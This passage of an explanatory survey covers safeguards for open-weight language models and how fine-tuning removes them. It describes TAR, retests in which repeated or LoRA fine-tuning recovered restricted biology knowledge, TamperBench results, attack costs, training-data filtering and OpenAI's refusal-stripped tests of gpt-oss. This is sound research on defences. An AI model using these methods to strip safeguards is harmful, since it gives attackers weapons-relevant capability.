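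Developers have also tried *unlearning*, further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. So far it has not been much more durable. According to Casper and colleagues, hostile fine-tuning has consistently undone the leading methods of both kinds within dozens of steps.

### How TAR simulates attacks during training

Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) for an attacker who can change the model's weights freely but has a limited budget, such as 500 fine-tuning steps. They assumed that nobody would spend a large fraction of the original training cost, because someone with that much money could train a model without safeguards. They did not try to stop jailbreaks, which do not change the weights.

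The team made two versions, both from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. One restricts expert knowledge related to biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and the other strengthens refusals. Both rely on *meta-learning*, which normally prepares a model to learn new tasks quickly. TAR instead uses it to look for weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress.

The training works as follows:

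1. The developer applies an ordinary safeguard. For the knowledge version, this is a form of unlearning that pushes the model's internal representation of dangerous text towards random noise.
2. The training program simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, usually on the kind of material that an attacker would use.
3. At several points during the attack, the program measures how well the safeguard is holding up.
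4. The program uses these measurements to calculate a change to the original weights that should make the attack less successful. It combines this with a second change that preserves ordinary ability.
5. The program discards the attacked weights, updates the original ones and starts again with another attack. It does this 750 times for the knowledge version and 100 times for the refusal version.

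In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

λ_TR × E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ; D_retain)

The first half measures how badly the safeguard performs under attack. θ is the weights before an attack, and attack(θ) is the weights after it. D_TR is test material that the simulated attacker has not trained on. L_TR is the *tamper-resistance loss*, which is low if the safeguard still works on this material. E is the average over the attacks used in training.

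The second half measures damage to the model's ordinary abilities. D_retain is a collection of harmless text, and L_retain is low if the model still handles that text well. The two λs are fixed numbers that set the balance between the halves. For biology and cybersecurity, tamper resistance had a weight of 4 and ordinary ability a weight of 1.

L_retain itself has two parts:

L_retain = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖² ]

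Here x is a piece of harmless text, and E is the average over many such pieces. L_LM is the model's error in predicting the next token, h is the model's internal activity as it reads x, and θ₀ denotes the weights at the start of this stage, after the ordinary safeguard was applied. The second part grows if the model starts to process harmless text differently than it did with weights θ₀.

Calculating exactly how each change in the original weights affects all 64 steps of the attack would take too much computing power for a model of this size, so TAR uses an approximation. It treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, works out which correction would help the attacked model, and applies that correction to the original. Even this required eight data-centre graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

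The defence depends heavily on the choice of L_TR. For the knowledge version, Tamirisa and colleagues maximised *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At maximum entropy, the model guesses at random. This kept the simulated attacks from making progress throughout all 64 steps. Earlier researchers had instead maximised the attacker's prediction error, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that a model trained this way produced a huge error in the first few steps of an attack, then the error soon fell and the attack succeeded. For the refusal version, they used the DPO loss, which is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

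### What the designers measured

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the knowledge version on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover expert knowledge that is close to the dangerous material without asking for it directly. Random guessing scores 25%. The team ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on each protected model for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, usually for 500 steps, and averaged the scores.

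| Subject | Score with no safeguard | Four other methods, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% to 66.0% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% to 47.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% to 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

On average, the attacks restored most of what the other methods had suppressed, but little of what TAR had suppressed. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by more than 10 percentage points on average. Changing the weight on tamper resistance shifts this tradeoff. In biology, with a weight of 1 instead of 4, general knowledge was 62.5%, but the score after attacks rose to 39.9%.

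Individual results varied widely around these averages. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the score at 30% or lower, close to the score from guessing. But six attacks raised it above 50%, and four of those reached at least 60%. The most effective attack reached 68%, almost the same as with no safeguard. Two of the four attacks that reached 60% used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA is popular because it needs less hardware, so a real attacker might well try it first.

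The refusal version achieved less. After fine-tuning on harmful conversations, it gave harmful answers to 63.9% of test prompts, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Before any tampering, it was easier to jailbreak than the ordinary model, with harmful answers to 31.4% of prompts instead of 14.7%. Its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

One kind of attack had beaten an earlier version of TAR, so its developers added it to the simulated attacks. The average score after attacks of that kind then fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. TAR can therefore be patched against known attacks, but the developer of an open-weight model has to know about them before release, while attackers can keep trying new ones for years afterwards.

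### Why "thousands" became "hundreds"

The numbers above come from the version of the paper published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Its abstract says that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". In an earlier version with the same title, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) wrote "thousands" instead of "hundreds" and reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

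The published version does not explain the change of wording, but an appendix suggests a likely reason. Fine-tuning uses examples in a random order, and the order can affect the result. The team had meant to vary the order between runs, but a standard piece of software overrode their settings. As a result, the test attacks used orders that had already occurred in the simulated attacks during TAR's training.

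After correcting the error, the team repeated one 1,000-step attack five times. TAR consistently resisted the attack for about 500 steps, but results then varied between runs, so the published tests use 500 steps.

An outside group had noticed the variation at 1,000 steps. It also found that an early TAR model revealed more of its supposedly restricted knowledge when questions were formatted as a chat. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to their collection of harmless text, which contained a lot of the material the model was supposed to forget. They cleaned the collection and trained new models. Both corrections depended on the team releasing its models and code, which many safeguard developers do not do.

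### The independent retests

The outside group, Qi, Wei and colleagues, published its results in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They tested the knowledge version of TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representation of harmful answers towards noise. They used only the kinds of attack that each defence was supposed to withstand, and checked their set-up with the designers of both.

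Qi and colleagues began by repeating three attacks that TAR's designers had tested, each lasting 1,000 steps. The TAR paper had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random order of the examples. The original results fell within the range they observed, but the highest-scoring run of each attack exceeded 60%. RepNoise had the same problem. At two of the three training speeds they tried, the worst run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

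An attacker can run the same program five times and keep the best result, so a defence that works in most runs offers little protection against a determined person. Small changes in the software or the training settings made the attacks on TAR even more reliable. Qi and colleagues traced part of TAR's effect to instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, when the prediction error rose sharply and probably damaged the model. When those steps were stable, the attack went smoothly. Tamirisa and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness in earlier methods and had chosen their entropy loss to avoid it.

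These attacks were twice as long as those in the published version of TAR, so they are mainly evidence against the claim that it resists attacks of thousands of steps. They don't directly disprove the claim that it resists 500-step attacks, but the designers' own results show that some of those succeed, including the two that used LoRA.

The retests also cast doubt on whether the training had removed anything from the models. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on harmless text whose content it was supposed to retain, and its score on the restricted biology questions largely recovered. That text should not have taught it the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Similarly, fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples was enough to make it answer many harmful questions again. Both methods appear to have hidden knowledge or behaviour without removing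 it, much as refusal training does.

TAR had side effects that the original tests missed. The corrected model no longer revealed more information in the chat format, but it had become too sensitive to harmless questions about biology. It also performed noticeably worse on a wider range of ordinary tasks and answered some harmful questions that the original Llama model would have refused.

Qi and colleagues also object to averaging results across attacks. Of the 28 attacks in the first version of the TAR paper, 20 were variations on one method with one dataset, and only two used LoRA. The two most effective attacks therefore had little influence on the average. An average reflects the expected result of an attack picked at random from the list, which may be a fair guide to accidental damage, but someone trying to remove the safeguard will look for an attack that works.

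### TamperBench and the ranking of defences

Until recently, each team tested its defence in its own way, which made comparisons difficult. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR. Most of the tampering methods fine-tuned the model on either harmful or harmless material, and one altered the model's internal activity while it was running.

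For each combination of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge. Without this limit, some attacks produced models that seemed dangerous because they never refused, but were too damaged to be of much use. In one unrestricted attack, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%.

Harmfulness was scored from 0 to 1, reflecting whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Every model, with or without a defence, scored at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it. Of the seven kinds of malicious fine-tuning and internal tampering, the three strongest each averaged between 0.81 and 0.84 across the models. Even fine-tuning on harmless material made models somewhat more harmful.

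Ordinary safety training did not have a consistent effect on tamper resistance. Among the Qwen3 models, the versions trained as assistants were slightly harder to tamper with than the raw versions. Among the Llama 3 models, the assistant versions ended up slightly more harmful than the raw ones, apparently because they gave better answers once they stopped refusing. Larger size did not help either. In a smaller set of tests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

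TAR reduced harmfulness in these tests, and under the most effective attack the TAR model's harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on general knowledge, compared with about 45% for the original model. Some of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. The loss is much larger than the one the TAR paper measured with a different test.

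Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defences themselves and applied them to three models.

| Defence | Result after malicious tampering |
|---|---|
| TAR | Average harmfulness fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no effect on the other two models |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Average harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the unprotected version on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
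| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Average harmfulness stayed at 0.70 or higher, and general knowledge on the Llama models collapsed to between 7% and 9% |

These results don't show that any one defence is clearly the best. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) named a method called Triplet as a leading defence in the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, from February 2026. The version published in August no longer does so, and concludes that current defences largely fail.

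The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. Such an attack is closer to what might happen when a company fine-tunes a model on data it has not checked carefully. With settings tuned for this attack, Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. The same tuned defences were largely ineffective against a full-strength attack.

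TamperBench has one important limit as a test of TAR. It measures whether models refuse harmful requests, while TAR's main version restricts knowledge. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, tested knowledge instead. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and paused every 100 steps to measure two things: the share of dangerous biology questions that the model got wrong, and its score on ordinary questions. They multiplied the two figures and added up the results over the whole attack:

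TRI = ∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt

Here t is the number of steps so far, and TRI is the tamper resistance integral. A model scores well only if it continues to lack knowledge of the dangerous subject and to perform well on everything else. TAR had the lowest score, about 0.15. An unprotected Llama model scored 0.316, and Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, which also had no special defence, scored highest at 0.358.

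TAR did extremely well on safety in this test but came last because its ordinary ability was so low during the attacks. Whether that is a failure depends on the purpose of the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that attacks which fail to recover the dangerous knowledge also leave the TAR model poor at everything else, and argue that this is the attacker's problem. A defender might want a model that becomes useless when someone tampers with it. But an honest user's model could also become useless if their training data happened to include some restricted material, and TamperBench found that much of the ability had gone before any attack began.

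*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* found in 2026 that defences against fine-tuning can also fail against changes that require no retraining. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues the same for self-hosted models in particular.

### What tampering costs

Researchers find it convenient to measure tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps, but an attacker cares more about time and money. In a paper first released in 2025, Casper and colleagues reported that the best tamper resistance confirmed by outsiders lasted several hundred steps. Designers often claim thousands or tens of thousands. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

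*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on AI and biological weapons, roughly estimates that 10,000 training steps on a model with about 7 billion weights would cost around $200, or 2 cents per step. At that rate, the 500 steps in TAR's published tests would cost about $10, and the 5,000 steps in the earlier version about $100. An attacker would probably need several attempts, but even 40 attempts, the number TamperBench allowed for each attack, would cost only about $400 at 500 steps each.

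Larger models cost more to fine-tune. If the cost per step rose in proportion to a model's size and the number of steps stayed the same, 500 steps on a model with 700 billion weights would cost about $1,000. That is only a guess, because the essay reports finding no published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with size. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so they might need fewer steps.

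Besides computing time, an attacker needs suitable examples and some skill. Neither is much of an obstacle to removing refusals. One dataset in the TAR tests contains 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Dangerous technical knowledge may be harder to find in a usable form, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether this could hold attackers back. The need for skill is probably shrinking, since AI agents can increasingly do the engineering work.

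### What a delay is worth

A safeguard that someone will eventually remove can still be useful if it lasts long enough for others to prepare. Governments could use the time to improve screening of synthetic DNA orders, or software companies could fix the flaws that a new model can find. But such preparations take months or years, and the delays measured so far are minutes or hours.

The essay calculates how much removing a safeguard would have to cost today to give a meaningful delay, such as keeping the cost above $10,000 for three years. If computing became cheaper only through better hardware, by a factor of 1.4 a year, removal would have to cost about $27,000 today. If better training methods also continued to reduce costs at their recent pace, the combined factor would be 4.2 a year, and removal would have to cost over $700,000 today. The higher figure may be too pessimistic, because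 that pace describes the cost of training a model from scratch, and fine-tuning an existing one may not become cheaper as quickly. Even $27,000 is more than 100 times the essay's $200 estimate.

The cost of training a similar model from scratch also limits what any safeguard can achieve. If removing the safeguard costs more than that, an attacker will train a new model instead, and training costs are falling.

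Defenders of this research reply that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. Qi and colleagues compare it to a safe. One common rating certifies that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of ordinary tools for 15 minutes, and buyers can decide whether that is enough. Qi and colleagues accept that TAR and RepNoise may make attacks harder in some cases, but want designers to state exactly which attacks a defence withstands and for how long. Tamirisa and colleagues describe tamper resistance as a supplement to other measures and acknowledge that attackers can eventually get around it.

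A little expense or effort deters some people. Someone who is merely curious or briefly angry may give up if a model refuses and the only way around the refusal is to rent a graphics card and learn to use it. But the difficulty of tampering deters such people only as long as nobody shares a modified copy, or as long as model hubs manage to remove the copies that appear.

The argument is stronger for users who mean no harm. A business that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions does not want to weaken its refusals, and won't look for a modified copy. A defence that survived such training would prevent accidents, and the results against TamperBench's weak attack suggest this goal is more realistic. Developers may also have a legal reason to pursue it. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that American law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so a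 developer whose safeguards are easy to remove might be liable for the consequences.

Tamper resistance is also more useful when the model stays on its developer's servers. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, where the provider can inspect the training data and test the modified model. Each extra step in an attack gives the provider another chance to notice it. If attackers run the model on their own machines, extra steps only add to the running time.

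This is one reason researchers have become more interested in what a model learns in the first place. Casper and colleagues report the strongest resistance, lasting thousands of steps of further training, in models whose developers filtered the training data.

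## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

TAR and refusal training both start with a model that has already learned the dangerous subject. A developer can instead remove text about that subject before training begins. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by training language models from scratch, which few researchers outside the large AI companies can afford to do. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

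### Hidden knowledge and absent knowledge

Fine-tuning can quickly undo refusal training and most unlearning because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues expected a model that had never acquired that knowledge to be much harder to misuse. An attacker would have to teach the model, which takes computing time, suitable texts and enough expertise to choose them.

Fine-tuning on harmless text had brought back much of the knowledge TAR was supposed to restrict. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia articles, the models' scores on dangerous biology did not improve. The same training quickly defeated *circuit breaking*, a defence that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful text.

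### How the filter works

Deep Ignorance targeted the subjects in the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the multiple-choice test that TAR's designers also used. The test's creators had collected 24,453 scientific papers on the subjects it covers, and the team designed the filter to find similar documents. The team did not work with actual instructions for weapons.

In the first stage, a program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model picked out from the papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data. This stage cleared more than 91% of roughly 410 million documents, and the search needs very little computing power.

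In the second stage, a small language model called ModernBERT reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to cover the target subject. The team trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples, including papers rewritten as lectures and exams so it would recognise the subject in other forms. Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computing as training one of the language models.

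The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the "strong filter" model, they skipped the second filtering stage and removed every document with two or more of the listed terms. For the "weak filter" model, they did the same during most of the training but used ModernBERT in the final stage of training, which contained more scientific text. This let some harmless documents back in.

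Both filters removed many harmless documents. In one test, the list of terms caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else. The list includes terms such as "bioinformatics", which also appear in harmless documents. ModernBERT wrongly removed documents too, partly because the team set it to reject anything with more than about a 1% chance of being on the target subject. It removed a news story about oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic and a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic. It also removed papers on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B, which a medical researcher might well want a model to know about.

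### What the filtered models knew

A model could score 46% on the multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest answer, while random guessing scores 25%. Three other language models chose the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 questions. They also made a second version of the test that measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so that it could not compare the options.

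| Model | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. They scored higher on the multiple-choice version, perhaps because they could still rule out some wrong answers or because some knowledge had got past the filter. The team also checked whether the filtered models were just less used to multiple-choice questions. Extra practice raised the scores of both the unfiltered and weak-filter models by about two percentage points, so the gap between them remained.

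General ability hardly changed. The weak-filter model's average score on four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading was slightly higher than the unfiltered model's. But these tests would probably miss many of the effects of removing so much medical text, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have affected the models in ways that standard tests do not measure.

The unfiltered model was also fairly weak. It scored 43% on the multiple-choice questions, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, scored 65%. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a model from acquiring a modest amount of knowledge. With a more capable model, there would be more knowledge for filtering to keep out, but the model might also learn more from whatever the filter missed.

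### Retraining the filtered models

For the main attack, the team fine-tuned each model on the papers that had defined what the filter should remove. The attack lasted about 10,000 steps and used 305 million tokens. The team ran it four times on each model, twice changing all the weights and twice using LoRA, which takes less compute and had defeated TAR in some tests.

The filtered models learned some of the missing biology, but even after 10,000 training steps they scored well below the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering was more than ten times as resistant as circuit breaking and a variant of it, the defences they added to finished models. They left out TAR because it took a lot of compute and was hard to get working reliably.

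The test ended at 10,000 steps, so the filtered models might have resisted for longer. The team points out that a better attack might also have succeeded sooner. Step counts can exaggerate the difference from earlier work. This attack used 16 examples per step, or 160,000 in total. TAR's published tests lasted only 500 steps but used up to 128 examples per step, or at most 64,000 in total. The attack on the filtered models therefore ran for 20 times as many steps but may have used only two and a half times as many examples.

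To strengthen the defence, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the scientific papers with incorrect facts and included the results in the final stage of training. This gave little extra protection and often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology. The team suspects that the false papers still familiarised the models with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess.

### What the attacker has to supply

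Such an attack takes little computing time. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, or 34 card-hours, compared with about 15,600 card-hours to train one of the models. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

The researchers expect the training material to be the harder part for an attacker. Creating the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy and its collections of papers cost over $200,000, so they estimate a good set of training texts could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable help from experts. Texts on actual weapons might be even harder to assemble. The team did not publish the documents its filter removed, which an attacker could have used to avoid some of this work.

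Removing refusals requires no such expertise, but nobody has measured how good the texts must be to teach a model a missing subject. The papers in the experiment came from PubMed, a public database, so much of the work may lie in finding and selecting texts, which AI systems can increasingly help with. If the first attacker shares the retrained model, others don't have to repeat that work.

### Documents in the prompt

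An attacker may not need to retrain the model. A language model can use information in its prompt even if that information was never in its training data, so the attacker can supply what is missing by pasting in a document or connecting the model to a search tool.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 new questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit breaking worked better because it disrupted the model's handling of the subject even when the prompt contained the answer. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than models with either alone. But none of the defences worked when the team fine-tuned the models and also gave them the summaries.

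In 2025, the team thought that search tools would give an attacker limited extra help, since someone who can find a document can also read it. O'Brien (2026), who led the filtering work, now considers this a mistake. He says he was thinking too much about chatbots and did not anticipate AI agents. He can program, yet he says agents that run his experiments around the clock help him enormously. Similarly, an attacker who already has the right papers could still benefit from a model that can apply them to a long task.

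O'Brien worries that *Deep Ignorance* gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering and that companies now treat filtering as a complete solution. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while but will fail as models become more capable. Developers would then need models that cannot learn the subject through fine-tuning or reason about it from a document. He thinks this will take new science, not just more of the existing methods.

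A reader who replied to his original announcement of the paper raised a related problem. A sufficiently capable model might work out the missing facts from the general chemistry and physics it did learn. The only sure way to prevent this would be to remove much of that knowledge too, or to weaken the model's reasoning. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too limited to test this properly.

### Later studies and larger models

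Anthropic published its own experiment the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's score on questions related to these weapons fell 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. The team calls this a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing. Filtering did not significantly lower scores on harmless tests. The team did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

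The study also found that a classifier that sorts examples accurately can still be a poor filter. The classifier that best separated harmful from harmless examples was too expensive to run on all the training data, so the team used it to double-check documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the examples, which language models had written, differed too much from real training documents. A developer may therefore pay to train a model on filtered data before discovering that the filter doesn't work.

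In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied how filtering changes with model size by training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They removed medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In one version they removed whole documents, and in another they removed only the medical tokens. Removing only the tokens did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

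Filtering had a greater effect on the larger models. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as a 1.8-billion-weight model trained without medical tokens while using about 1/7,000 of the computing. Matching a model of that size trained without medical documents took about 1/30 of the computing.

Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for removing whole documents, which is closer to the method in *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned models on medical text until the models caught up with an unfiltered one. At the largest size, a model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much text as one treated with a leading unlearning method, while a model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as much. The two studies covered different subjects and compared filtering with different defences, but this result suggests that the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*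 may not apply generally.

Larger models also needed less fine-tuning to catch up, relative to the computing used for their original training. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering could shrink again in very large models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that a filter misses. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about 3 trillion weights, is roughly 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so we can infer little about it from either study.

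Filtering is also the main safeguard in some models that work with genes and proteins instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Other researchers later improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. But as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so we don't know how much protection the filter provided.

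### Which abilities filtering can remove

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering can build durable safeguards when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering from the training data. It has not done so for narrower scientific topics or for simple tendencies, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. They also caution that results depend on the details of the filtering, since OpenAI found a filter ineffective in gpt-oss.

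O'Brien and colleagues suggest that knowledge and tendencies respond differently to filtering because scientific knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. A model that never sees those documents has no other way to learn most of the facts. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no special facts. A model can pick up such behaviour from all sorts of text, and a few examples may be enough to bring it out.

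To test this explanation, the team attacked a model that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered version. It was also much easier to manipulate with a prompt containing examples of harmful answers, possibly because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. These models had only 1.7 billion weights, so larger ones might behave differently.

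A model may not need to know a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the model that had never seen medical tokens refused about twice as many as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. But the model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Developers can therefore combine filtering with refusal training, but how well the combination works depends on how they filter.

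Narrow topics are probably hard to keep out of a model because so much related material remains in the training data. A model that has learned general virology may need only a few papers to learn about one virus, whereas a model trained without virology has to learn the basics first. This would also fit the case of Stable Diffusion, which could already generate people and needed few images to learn nudity again.

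Removing a whole field from the training data makes the model less useful to people who need that field for legitimate work. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping dangerous sentences in the data with a special marker before each one, so that the model learns to treat them differently. This preserves more useful knowledge but also leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights. Chen and colleagues warn that jailbreaks may draw out what a model has learned in a similar way. Someone who controls the weights could also try to remove the distinction by fine-tuning.

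A company that hosts its models can partly avoid this drawback by giving the public a filtered model and offering an unfiltered one to approved researchers, as Rathi and Radford suggest. The developer of an open-weight model cannot choose who downloads it, so everyone gets the same filtered model.

### Why hacking is the hard case

Much of the knowledge needed for hacking is also needed for ordinary programming. To repair a security flaw, a programmer has to understand how an attacker could use it. A filter that removed everything useful to attackers would also make the model worse at writing safe code. Most customers would hardly notice if a model knew little about dangerous biological viruses, but programming is one of the main things they pay for. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate hacking knowledge from programming knowledge.

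Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October 2026, before releasing the weights, the company announced that it had reduced the model's hacking ability (Baptista, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error. It wanted to preserve the model's general programming skills.

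On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. It still did better than the company's previous model. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would extend the limit of hacking ability. That is a much more modest goal than keeping hacking knowledge out of a model, because the model can still be good at hacking as long as other models are better.

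In tests by the American and British governments, the safeguards on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from trying to develop working attacks on software flaws, NIST reports. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5.

O'Brien thinks the results on Moonshot's test look weak and that one could plausibly accuse the company of "safetywashing", or advertising a safety measure that achieves little. The scores also don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the lost ability. It may take less than in *Deep Ignorance*, because a model that can already program well has less to learn about hacking than a model without virology knowledge has to learn about viruses. The operator can also give the model public reports of software flaws to read while it works.

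## gpt-oss: testing the modified model before release

Moonshot's scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro describe the model as the company released it, but anyone with the weights can train it further. OpenAI faced the same problem before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more safety tests were necessary, according to heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. OpenAI then removed the refusals from copies of the model, trained some of those copies to be as capable as possible in dangerous subjects, and used the results to help decide whether to publish the weights.

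### Why the released version is not enough

Developers had usually estimated the risk of an open-weight model by measuring how often it refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the published version, which a determined attacker will modify. If an attacker can remove the refusals, developers should measure the risk of the model without them.

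One of OpenAI's tests asks for long written answers about creating biological threats, and experts score about 20% on it. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but the modified version scored higher than the experts. Someone who saw only the released version's score would have concluded that the model was useless for this purpose.

Casper and colleagues warn that testing only the released version also gives developers an incentive to add superficial safeguards, which improve the test results but do little to stop an attacker.

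OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets capability levels for severe risks. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI left out the framework's remaining category, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was not close to High there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

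### How the modified model scored

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had judged below High in both subjects. In biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate the most someone might get out of the hosted model with jailbreaks. They also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

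| Biology test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the other open models |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above R1-0528 |
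| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, above the other open models |

The one-point lead over o3 means little. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, and in the model card's results for the released version, o3 is ahead on that test too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528.

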